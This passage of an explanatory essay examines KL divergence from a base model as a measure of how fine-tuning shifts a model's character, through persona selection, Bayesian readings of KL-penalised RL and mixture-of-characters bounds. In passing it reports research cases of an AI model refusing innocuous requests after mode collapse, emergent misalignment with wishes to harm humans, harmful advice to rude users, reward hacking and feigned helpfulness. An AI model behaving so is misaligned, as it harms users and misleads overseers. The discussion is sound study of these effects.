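# KL divergence from the base model as a measure of how far fine-tuning moves a language model's character

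## Characters in a pretrained model and the definition of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951. People who train language models use it to track how far fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, has moved the model from its starting point. They usually give the result in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

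Suppose a training run moves a model by 10 nats of KL divergence, and the model now answers questions as a polite and knowledgeable assistant. The 10 nats have an exact meaning in terms of the probabilities of texts. Whether they also measure how much the model's character changed depends on how a language model comes to contain characters.

### Predicting text and modelling its authors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A language model can therefore be defined as a probability distribution over strings, which is the definition *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses. A base model is a language model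 that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations.

People wrote most of the text that language models are trained on, and what comes next in a document depends a good deal on who is writing it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed this effect with a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believed one set of propositions, a second type believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article had a single author, whose type was not labeled. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear classifier could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of new articles. Setting that state to the average for the first type of author made the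 network produce that type's propositions 89% of the time. The encyclopedia and the network's output were both incoherent as a whole, but individual articles mostly had a consistent author.

Real text is messier, and Andreas is clear that real models infer its authors less cleanly. Still, something similar appeared in an older experiment he recounts, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. They found one neuron whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaint.

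A character, which most sources call a persona, is a richer version of the same kind of hidden variable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the latent characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still be one persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant. By this definition, a character is a disposition across many situations, including ones that never come up. KL divergence compares only the probabilities of text in the situations someone chose to sample, which causes much of the difficulty in inferring character from it.

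### How the Assistant becomes the default speaker

A base model can play an assistant, though imperfectly, without fine-tuning. Developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's next line. One early prompt put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The preceding text makes a helpful reply the likely continuation without changing the model's weights.

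Post-training changes the network's parameters, typically by training on example dialogues and then by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that score well. Afterwards, the Assistant is the character that speaks by default in a chat, even without an elaborate prompt.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many human, fictional and artificial characters, and that post-training elicits and refines one of them. The paper formally describes this as a change in probabilities. Pretraining produces a distribution over personas, which includes hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input with a response and serves as evidence about these hypotheses. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would respond that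 way gain weight, and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution over possible Assistants, which the context of a conversation narrows further. Under this view, one can predict an AI assistant's behaviour by asking what this Assistant would do.

The persona account explains some odd results. For instance, fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to express a wish to harm humans, an effect known as emergent misalignment. On this account, the training examples raised the weight of malicious or subversive authors, who also say other unpleasant things.

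Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts, that models always stay in character, or that post-training teaches no new skills. They also leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything an AI assistant does. In a shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is less confident about how complete the explanation is and whether it will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

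There is some evidence against the strictest version, on which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses that the base model already had. In one test, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a pleasant probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it came up tails. They then let the model continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model typically stayed near even odds across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to be the user's. Marks and colleagues judge the strict version somewhat too strong.

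*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short stories about human characters with arbitrary quirks. In one set, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. The Assistant picked up the habit of talking about bees, so it evidently resembled the helpful characters in some way that affected what it learned. This fits the persona account. But third-person stories about humans are not direct evidence of the Assistant's character, and it is hard to believe that pretraining supplied a persona that answers prohibitions with remarks about bees. The training seems to have attached something new to an existing type of character. That character is also not completely fixed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant to a direction in the model's internal activations, and finds that certain prompts,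 and even some ordinary conversations, can push the model away from the Assistant's end of it.

In the public discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results equally well. If training on insecure code had left the model harmless, they could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers and very little from malicious ones. One of the post's authors replied that the training examples looked egregious, not careless, and pointed to another experiment, in which training on archaic bird names led a model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The critic conceded that the bird-name result was harder to explain away.

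I think the critic has a point about the insecure code, though, since that prediction depends on how common each kind of author is.

Without those weights, the theory predicts the direction of a change but not its size. Another commenter suggested asking how many bits of evidence it would take to raise a hypothesis to a given probability in the model. KL divergence seems like the natural way to count those bits, especially since fine-tuning with a KL penalty can be interpreted as Bayesian inference with the original model as the prior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) worked out this interpretation in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

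### The definition, with two words

Write π for the fine-tuned model and π₀ for the base model. The KL divergence from the fine-tuned to the base model is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

where the sum runs over all possible texts y. For each text, one takes the ratio of its two probabilities, then the logarithm of that ratio, and weights the result by how often the fine-tuned model produces the text. The total is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give nats, and logarithms to base 2 give bits.

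In a simple example, the vocabulary has two words, "sure" and "no", and each response is one word long. The base model produces each word half the time. The fine-tuned model produces "sure" 90% of the time.

| Word | Fine-tuned | Base | Ratio | Log of ratio | Weighted by fine-tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.588 | 0.529 |
| no | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.161 |

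The last column adds up to 0.368 nats. Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, gives 0.531 bits.

A KL divergence of 10 nats means that a response from the fine-tuned model is, on a geometric average, e¹⁰ or about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the base model. This factor need not reflect a large change in the model, because small changes in the probability of each token can multiply to 22,000 over a long response.

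### From single tokens to whole responses

Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over its tokens. Averaging over responses y to a prompt x gives the chain rule:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π₀(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

The left side is the sequence-level KL, which is the divergence for whole responses. The terms inside the brackets are per-token KLs, each comparing the two models' next-token distributions after the same preceding text y_<t. The E denotes an average over responses that the fine-tuned model writes.

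That average weights each context by how often the fine-tuned model produces it. If the toy example had a second word, and the two models agreed completely after "sure" but differed by 2 nats after "no", the second position would add only 0.2 nats, because the fine-tuned model says "no" a tenth of the time. The total would be 0.568 nats. The fine-tuned model could therefore behave very strangely after "no" and the KL would rise only slightly.

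Response length matters just as much, and a KL figure is close to uninterpretable without it. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 50 tokens has a sequence-level KL of 1 nat, one of 500 tokens has 10, and one of 5,000 tokens has 100. A total of 10 nats spread evenly over 20 tokens is 0.5 nats per token, which in the two-word vocabulary is roughly a shift from 50% to 95%. Spread over 2,000 tokens, it is 0.005 nats per token, roughly a shift from 50% to 55%.

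Summing over every possible text is impossible, so researchers estimate KL from samples. The simplest method draws responses from the fine-tuned model and averages the log-ratios. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. In the two-word example, one draw in ten gives −1.609. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by computing the exact per-token KL at each position of the sampled text and adding these up, which leaves the average unchanged and never increases the variance. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also computes the sequence-level figure from token-level estimates.

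### Why KL is not a distance

People often speak of KL as a distance, but it lacks several properties that a distance has.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the example, so that the base model supplies the samples, gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert explains that the usual penalty in reinforcement learning is the "reverse" KL, with samples from the model in training, while supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset minimises a "forward" KL, with samples from the data. Published results use both directions. Lambert cites a finding that KL predicts how much a model forgets of its earlier abilities. The formula in that work puts the original model first, so its values are not comparable with those in a reinforcement learning log.

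KL also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a first stage of training raises the probability of "sure" from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. The first stage has a KL of 0.368 nats and the second 0.071, for a total of 0.439, but the KL of the final model from the base model is 0.637 nats. The total can also be larger than the direct KL. If the second stage instead undoes the first, the two stages total 0.879 nats, while the direct KL is zero. The KLs of successive training stages therefore do not generally add up to the KL between the final model and the base model.

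KL divergence is infinite whenever the fine-tuned model sometimes produces a text to which the base model gives probability zero. Neural language models ordinarily give every token some probability, so the practical problem is very large values. If the fine-tuned model always produces a token that had a base probability of one in a million, that adds 13.8 nats, whatever the token means. Dropping a word adds much less. If the fine-tuned model never produces "no" where the base model produced it half the time, that adds only 0.693 nats.

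Finally, the measured KL depends on the prompts. Researchers usually report an average over a collection of prompts, where a change confined to rare ones can be hard to see. If the KL is 0.1 nats on 99% of prompts and 100 nats on the rest, the average is about 1.1 nats, but a collection that misses the rare prompts will give 0.1. Changes of character can be limited to certain prompts in this way. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character began giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting Assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. The experiment did not measure KL, but an average over polite conversations could not have captured this behavior.

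### Base model and reference model

The formula above compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. Most KL figures from actual training runs compare it with a reference model, the model used as the starting point for measurement. Sometimes the reference model is the base model. Lambert shows one such run, which applied reinforcement learning directly to a 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-2-7B, with no KL penalty; the logged KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased. More often the reference model has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on dialogues and speaks as the Assistant. Some recent recipes, including those for Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3, use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

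The usual reference model has already been fine-tuned into a version of the Assistant, so a KL divergence of ten nats from it measures the difference between two versions of the Assistant. It leaves out the step from the base model to the first version. The divergences of the separate training stages do not sum to the total, so the only way to get the full figure is to sample text from the final model and score it under the base model.

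## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian conditioning

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that scores each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from an automatic check of the answer and is then called a verifiable reward.

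If training only maximizes the average reward, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a flawless reward, because variety does not raise the average.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty. Training then maximises

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for response y and π₀ is the reference model, which for now can be the base model. The coefficient β is the price of a nat in units of reward. At β = 0.1, a change that costs 5 nats has to bring in at least 0.5 of extra reward to be worth making.

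### The optimum

For a single prompt, the objective written out is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) differentiates this with respect to each π(y), using a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the maximum,

r(y) − β ( log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

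Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The best model's probability for each response is therefore the base probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Lambert calls the resulting distribution the reward-tilted reference. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π\* as the posterior.

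A second calculation shows what training does with this target. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log[ π\*(y)/π₀(y) ] + β log Z. If one puts that back into the objective, the terms in π₀ cancel and what remains is

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the model being trained, so raising the objective is equivalent to lowering the model's KL divergence from π\*. The maximum is unique because KL is zero only when two distributions are identical. The penalty uses a different KL divergence, which measures how far the model is from the base model.

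Statisticians call this procedure variational inference. When a posterior is too complicated to compute, they choose a family of distributions they can handle and look for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. Here the family is every distribution the network can produce with some setting of its weights.

Korbak and colleagues also derive the result using Bayes' rule. Suppose a yes-or-no variable records whether a response is good, and the probability of "yes" for response y is exp(r(y)), with β set to 1. By Bayes' rule, the distribution over responses given a "yes" is π\*, and Z is the probability that a response from the base model gets a "yes". For exp(r) to be a probability, no reward can be above zero. If rewards have an upper limit, this condition can be met by subtracting the same number from every reward, which changes Z but not π\*.

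### An example with three responses

Suppose the base model can answer a question in three ways.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 0.10 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.660 |
| curt | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.268 |
| rude | 0.60 | 0 | 0.439 | 0.072 |
| KL from the base model | | | 0.068 nats | 1.061 nats |

At β = 1 the three factors are 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Multiplying the base model's probabilities by these factors gives 0.272, 0.495 and 0.600, and dividing each product by their sum, 1.366, gives the fourth column. At β = 0.25 the factors are 54.6, 7.39 and 1, so the helpful response goes from least to most likely.

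Even then, the optimal model gives some rude responses. A model that was always helpful would get the full reward of 1, but its KL from the base model would be 2.30 nats, so its objective at β = 0.25 would be 0.42. The optimal model's average reward is only 0.79, but its objective is higher, at 0.53.

After fine-tuning, the odds between any two responses are the base model's odds times exp(reward difference/β). The odds of the helpful response against the curt one start at 1 to 3 and end at about 2.5 to 1. The same rule gives the odds between two characters when their writing gets different rewards.

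### Conditioning on an event

Now let the reward be 1 if a response belongs to some set S, such as the polite responses or the correct ones, and 0 otherwise. The optimum multiplies every response in S by the same factor, exp(1/β), so their proportions to one another stay as they were. As β falls towards zero the factor grows without limit and the other responses vanish:

π\*(y) → π₀(y) / π₀(S) for y in S, and 0 for every other y

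This distribution is the base model conditioned on S in the ordinary sense of conditional probability. Drawing responses from the base model and discarding those outside S would produce the same distribution without training. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with curse words get probability zero, and all others keep their relative probabilities.

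The KL is easy to compute here, because the ratio π\*(y)/π₀(y) equals 1/π₀(S) for every response that the conditioned model can give:

KL(π\* ‖ π₀) = −log π₀(S)

Conditioning on an event that the base model produces half the time gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the base model. An event with a base probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9 nats, and ten nats correspond to about one in 22,000. In the example above, the base model avoids rudeness 40% of the time, so conditioning on that gives 0.92 nats and leaves 25% helpful and 75% curt responses.

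No other way of guaranteeing the event is cheaper. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that any distribution q that always produces S satisfies

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀(·|S)) − log π₀(S)

The always-helpful model costs 2.30 nats, of which 0.92 go towards avoiding rudeness and 1.39 towards changing the mix of what is left.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the case where fine-tuning makes an event more likely but not certain. It splits the KL into one part for the change in success rate and two for changes within the successes and within the failures. Raising the share of non-rude responses from 40% to 90%, with no other change, produces a KL of 0.55 nats. Raising it from 90% to 100% adds another 0.37 nats.

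With a positive β and a finite reward, the optimum never reaches certainty, but at common settings it comes very close. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of a common β for verifiable rewards and describes β = 1 as far above normal use. For an event with a base probability of one in a thousand, β = 1 raises the probability to only 0.27%, while β = 0.04 multiplies the odds by about 72 billion. At such low settings, the optimum is practically a conditioned base model, but whether the trained model is one depends on whether training reaches that optimum.

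### Whether training reaches the optimum

Nobody can compute π\* by listing all responses. Instead, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, the model samples responses during training, receives a reward and a KL penalty for them, and updates its weights step by step. There are several reasons to think this process often produces a policy other than π\*.

One of them is a matter of implementation. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, adds an estimate of the KL directly to its loss. The estimate is correct on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that its gradient is not. Of the four arrangements the paper analyses, only subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the right gradient on average. Putting the plain log-ratio in the loss instead gives a gradient that averages to zero, so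 on average there is no penalty. The formula for GRPO's version implies that its gradient at each token is that of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. That objective has a different optimum. In the paper's experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, arrangements with the correct gradient gave better results both on the training domain and outside it.

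The final model also depends on the training procedure. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies "reference resets", in which the current model periodically becomes the new reference. If every stage reached its optimum, resetting would produce the same model as keeping the original reference and lowering β on a matching schedule. In the experiments, lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better still. The two methods have the same theoretical optimum but produced different models, so at least one did not reach that optimum.

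Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, point to mode collapse as further evidence. Models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one way of earning reward and stop producing others that are equally good. For instance, a model that learns to avoid harm may start refusing innocuous requests. Under exact conditioning, equally good responses would keep their relative frequencies. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a constructed example in which training can get stuck in a false optimum at every positive strength of the penalty. The example does not show that this happens in language models, but it means that the penalty alone does not guarantee that training reaches the true optimum.

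### Whether the network can represent it

Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions the network can produce, in which case training can at best find the closest available one. The next-token probabilities of π\* show why this could be a real problem:

π\*(y_t | y_<t) = π₀(y_t | y_<t) · E[ exp(r/β) | y_≤t ] / E[ exp(r/β) | y_<t ]

The averages are over all the ways the base model might finish the response. Suppose the reward is for correct answers, β is tiny, and the base model would succeed 10% of the time from the current point but 30% of the time after writing a certain token. Conditioning then triples the probability of that token. To match π\* exactly, a network would need to estimate accurately, at every token, how likely the base model is to succeed from there. For a long proof or computer task, this is about as hard as completing the proof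 or task.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged as the prior and trains a small separate network to predict future reward. At run time, the model attempts a task many times in parallel, and the method drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. With enough attempts and an accurate prediction, this samples from the posterior, though the predictor used in the paper is a simplification. On shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat GRPO. So one can approximate the posterior without fine-tuning the language model, and the Bayesian formula describes a target that doesn't depend on any training run.

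### Whether the reward is evidence

If r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then the likelihood exp(r) is literally that probability, and the update is Bayes' rule. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, from a human estimate of the probability that an output has some property.

Most rewards are not of this kind, and it can be hard to say what observation they correspond to. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a reward for having a cat in a camera image, which clearly corresponds to conditioning on a cat, with a reward for images that people find beautiful. The beauty reward could correspond to conditioning on the world being more beautiful than expected, or on someone trying to please the rater. Likewise, rewarding helpfulness could select for a very helpful AI or for one pretending to be helpful.

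The developer also chooses how strong the evidence is. Dividing β by four has the same effect as making the same observation four times, and Hubinger and colleagues describe training with no penalty as an infinite update, as if the observation were absolute truth. Lambert recounts that the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL instead of a fixed β. A controller raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by up to 2% at a time. This is a sensible way to make runs comparable, but ordinary evidence does not become weaker when it moves someone's beliefs further than planned. The human judgements behind a reward model are also noisy. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

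A more basic limit is that the formula applies to each prompt separately. It specifies how the probabilities of responses to a prompt should change given the rewards on that same prompt, and the objective does not constrain responses to prompts outside training. In the persona account, good behaviour on one prompt is evidence about a single Assistant who also answers all the others. Networks may well generalise this way, but it does not follow from the derivation.

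The derivation also doesn't show how the network produces its text. The "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" described by Hubinger and colleagues is that RLHF produces a predictive model that implements some conditional of the pretrained distribution, rather than, say, an agent that optimises for reward. They consider it plausible but uncertain, and they think a KL penalty would support it if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice. Their main worry is that training could repurpose the machinery a model uses to predict goal-directed people, so that it chooses the model's own actions. A predictive model and an agent could have the same output probabilities on the training prompts, and therefore the same KL.

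### Whether the reference model is the base model

The usual reference model is already a version of the Assistant, so the formula describes only the change from that model. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) compares alignment techniques to the layers of a cake, where the posterior of each stage is the prior of the next.

If two stages of penalised reinforcement learning have rewards r₁ and r₂ and coefficients β₁ and β₂, and both reach their optimum, the final model is proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ ). The evidence from the two stages adds up on top of the base model. Supervised fine-tuning, however, has no reward and no KL penalty. It fits the model to a set of example dialogues, and how far the model moves depends on factors such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Hubinger and colleagues see supervised fine-tuning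 as a continuation of pretraining that supplies more evidence than a prompt can hold, at least when the examples resemble pretraining data. Still, no formula ties the result to the base model's probabilities.

Sometimes the reference model changes during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the recent version of the model that generated the training samples. Such a penalty limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large divergence from the base model.

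### What the account leaves unexplained

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters. It also does not explain Bai and co-authors' empirical finding that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

A short calculation partly explains the square-root relationship. Suppose rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying the base model's distribution by exp(r/β) and rescaling raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly σ·√(2·KL). But this describes the optima for different values of β, whereas Bai and co-authors tracked a single training run, which need not pass through any of them.

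Korbak adds in the thesis that different algorithms can approximate the same posterior in different ways, and that researchers know little about the algorithms' inductive biases, including whether some favour agentic behaviour.

### Training without a penalty

An obvious objection to the Bayesian interpretation is that many developers no longer use the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty (β = 0), the base model drops out of the objective. With a yes-or-no reward, a model that gives the same correct answer every time then scores as well as the base model conditioned on being correct, so the objective doesn't favor conditioning over other solutions that are always correct.

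The KL penalty has become less common mainly in training with verifiable rewards and tools. Besides the Kimi recipes, Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. In TMax, a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the algorithms DAPO and GSPO also omit the penalty. According to Lambert, training on long tasks tends to fail for a different reason, when the model being updated drifts away from the version that generated the samples. Newer methods therefore limit that drift instead.

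Other developers have kept the KL penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the penalty caused the variety of outputs to collapse, and eventually the reward as well. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, phases out the penalty by lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. This gave about 2% better accuracy than training with no penalty at all. Even when developers keep the penalty, they do so to stabilize training, and they choose β for its effect on the reward curve. A schedule that ends at zero also leaves no well-defined posterior.

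Hubinger and colleagues discuss a partial defence, which is that any limit on KL may be enough, even if it does not appear in the objective. They cite a finding by Gao and co-authors that the KL penalty acts much like early stopping. They concede that the mathematical result does not cover such implicit limits.

### RL's Razor

A stronger reply is that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting model even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty, training dozens of models with different settings for each method. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning did almost as well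 as before on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised ones often did much worse.

To find out why, they built a toy task that took little enough compute to run hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothes and to label pictures of digits as even or odd, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. They then fine-tuned it on the digits only and measured how much it forgot about clothes. Supervised training used arbitrary labels, such as 0 for every even number and 1 for every odd one. Reinforcement learning rewarded any label of the right parity, so the network could keep whatever mix of labels it already used.

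Forgetting followed a single curve for both methods when plotted against the KL from the original model, measured on the new task. In the toy network, a quadratic fit to this curve had an R² of 0.96. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in internal activations reached at most 0.55. For the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71, though people often quote only the 0.96.

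Two further tests support the idea that the distribution of the training data matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the original network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a comparison of four training methods on science questions, the two that used the model's own samples kept it closer to its starting point than the two that used outside text, whether or not they also used wrong answers as negative examples.

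In the proposed mechanism, each round of training samples from the current model and reinforces the successes, which pushes the model towards its own distribution conditioned on success. As shown above, that is the nearest distribution that always succeeds. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to the successful model with the smallest KL from the starting point, provided that the set of representable models has a certain geometric form and each round fits its target almost exactly. They acknowledge that the set of models a neural network can represent does not generally have this form. If the network could represent every distribution, the endpoint would be the starting model conditioned on success, even without a KL penalty.

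*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples, and finds that supervised training on samples refreshed every epoch gets much of the benefit. But in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) varied one factor at a time while training small models to imitate larger ones, and found no consistent advantage to using a model's own samples. The learning rate mattered far more: average scores on other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate, and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. This makes it doubtful that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting by itself, but it doesn't overturn the comparison in *RL's Razor*, because these models were imitating a teacher rather than learning from a reward.

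Luo and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning still caused severe forgetting on a series of recent tasks that combine images and text. They argue that KL on the new task predicts forgetting only if the new task is similar enough to the old ones. The KL on an old task's own prompts bounds the loss on that task, and the same presumably holds for character.

Even when training stays near the starting model, it may not produce the distribution that conditioning would. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that, without KL regularisation, the model collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most probable at the start. Common successes appear in the samples more often than rare ones, so training reinforces them more and their lead keeps growing. In the example with three responses, suppose the reward is for not being rude. Conditioning keeps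 the curt and helpful responses at 3 to 1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the base model. Collapsing onto the curt response gives 1.20 nats. The two divergences differ by only 0.29 nats, but the collapsed model never gives the helpful response.

The language experiments in *RL's Razor* also started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, rather than a base model. This model already answers as an assistant, and staying close to it preserves whatever character its earlier fine-tuning produced.

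## What a character costs if the base model is a mixture of characters

Conditioning the base model on an event of probability w moves it by log(1/w) nats. In the examples so far, the event was a property that a reader can check in the text, such as politeness. A reader can't observe a character directly, and two different characters may write the same sentence. Calculating how far a character is from the base model therefore requires an assumption about how characters contribute to the base model's text.

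### The mixture and its bound

The simplest assumption is a weighted sum. Suppose character k writes a text y with probability p_k(y) and has a prior weight w_k in the base model. Then

π₀(y) = Σ_k w_k · p_k(y), with Σ_k w_k = 1

Sampling from this sum is the same as picking a character at random according to the weights and having it write the whole text. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter studies such mixtures as general predictors of unknown sequences. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to base models, which they call persona mixture models. They replace the sum with an integral over the possible states of a speaker (emotions, beliefs, goals), with weights that depend on the dialogue so far.

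Now suppose fine-tuning moves the model entirely to character k. The cost has an upper limit, which takes two lines to prove:

π₀(y) ≥ w_k · p_k(y) for every text y, since the other terms of the sum are never negative

KL(p_k ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼p_k} [ log( p_k(y) / π₀(y) ) ] ≤ log( 1 / w_k )

The bound does not depend on the length of the text or on the other characters. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) says that this simple trick may take some time to absorb.

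A character with a prior weight of one in a thousand therefore has a KL divergence from the base model of at most 6.9 nats, and a character with a weight of one in a million has at most 13.8. Over a response of 500 tokens, 13.8 nats averages less than 0.03 nats per token, so a switch to the second character could be hard to notice in a log of per-token KL.

The exact cost is often lower than the bound. By Bayes' rule, the weight of character k after the text y is w_k(y) = w_k · p_k(y) / π₀(y), so

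KL(p_k ‖ π₀) = E_{y∼p_k} [ log( w_k(y) / w_k ) ]

The KL divergence is therefore the average logarithm of the factor by which the character's own writing raises its weight. If a character starts with a weight of 0.1% and its one-line replies typically raise that only to 1%, because many other characters would have replied the same way, the divergence is 2.3 nats. It reaches 6.9 nats only when the text leaves no doubt about which character is writing.

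An example shows where in the text the KL divergence arises. Suppose a pirate character has a prior weight of one in a thousand and picks each word at random from ten nautical words, while every other character picks at random from a hundred words that include those ten. Each of the pirate's words is then ten times as probable under the pirate as under the others.

| Word | Pirate's weight before the word | Cost of the word (nats) | Running total |
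|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.22 | 4.51 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 1.70 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 50.0% | 0.60 | 6.81 |
| 5 | 90.9% | 0.09 | 6.90 |
| 6 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 6.91 |

After six words the base model predicts almost exactly as the pirate would, so the rest of the text adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Real characters take more text to identify, which spreads the same total over more tokens.

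Fine-tuning can raise a character's weight without raising it to 1. If the weight goes from w to v and the other characters keep their relative proportions, the KL divergence from the base model is at most v·log(v/w) + (1−v)·log((1−v)/(1−w)). For a one-in-a-thousand character raised to 90%, this bound is 5.9 nats. Raising the character to 100% increases the bound to about 6.9 nats.

### Selection cost and refinement cost

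The KL divergence described so far comes from selection, in which fine-tuning only raises the weight of a character that the base model already contains. Fine-tuning can also refine a character, so that it writes in a way no character in the base model does, and this adds to the KL divergence.

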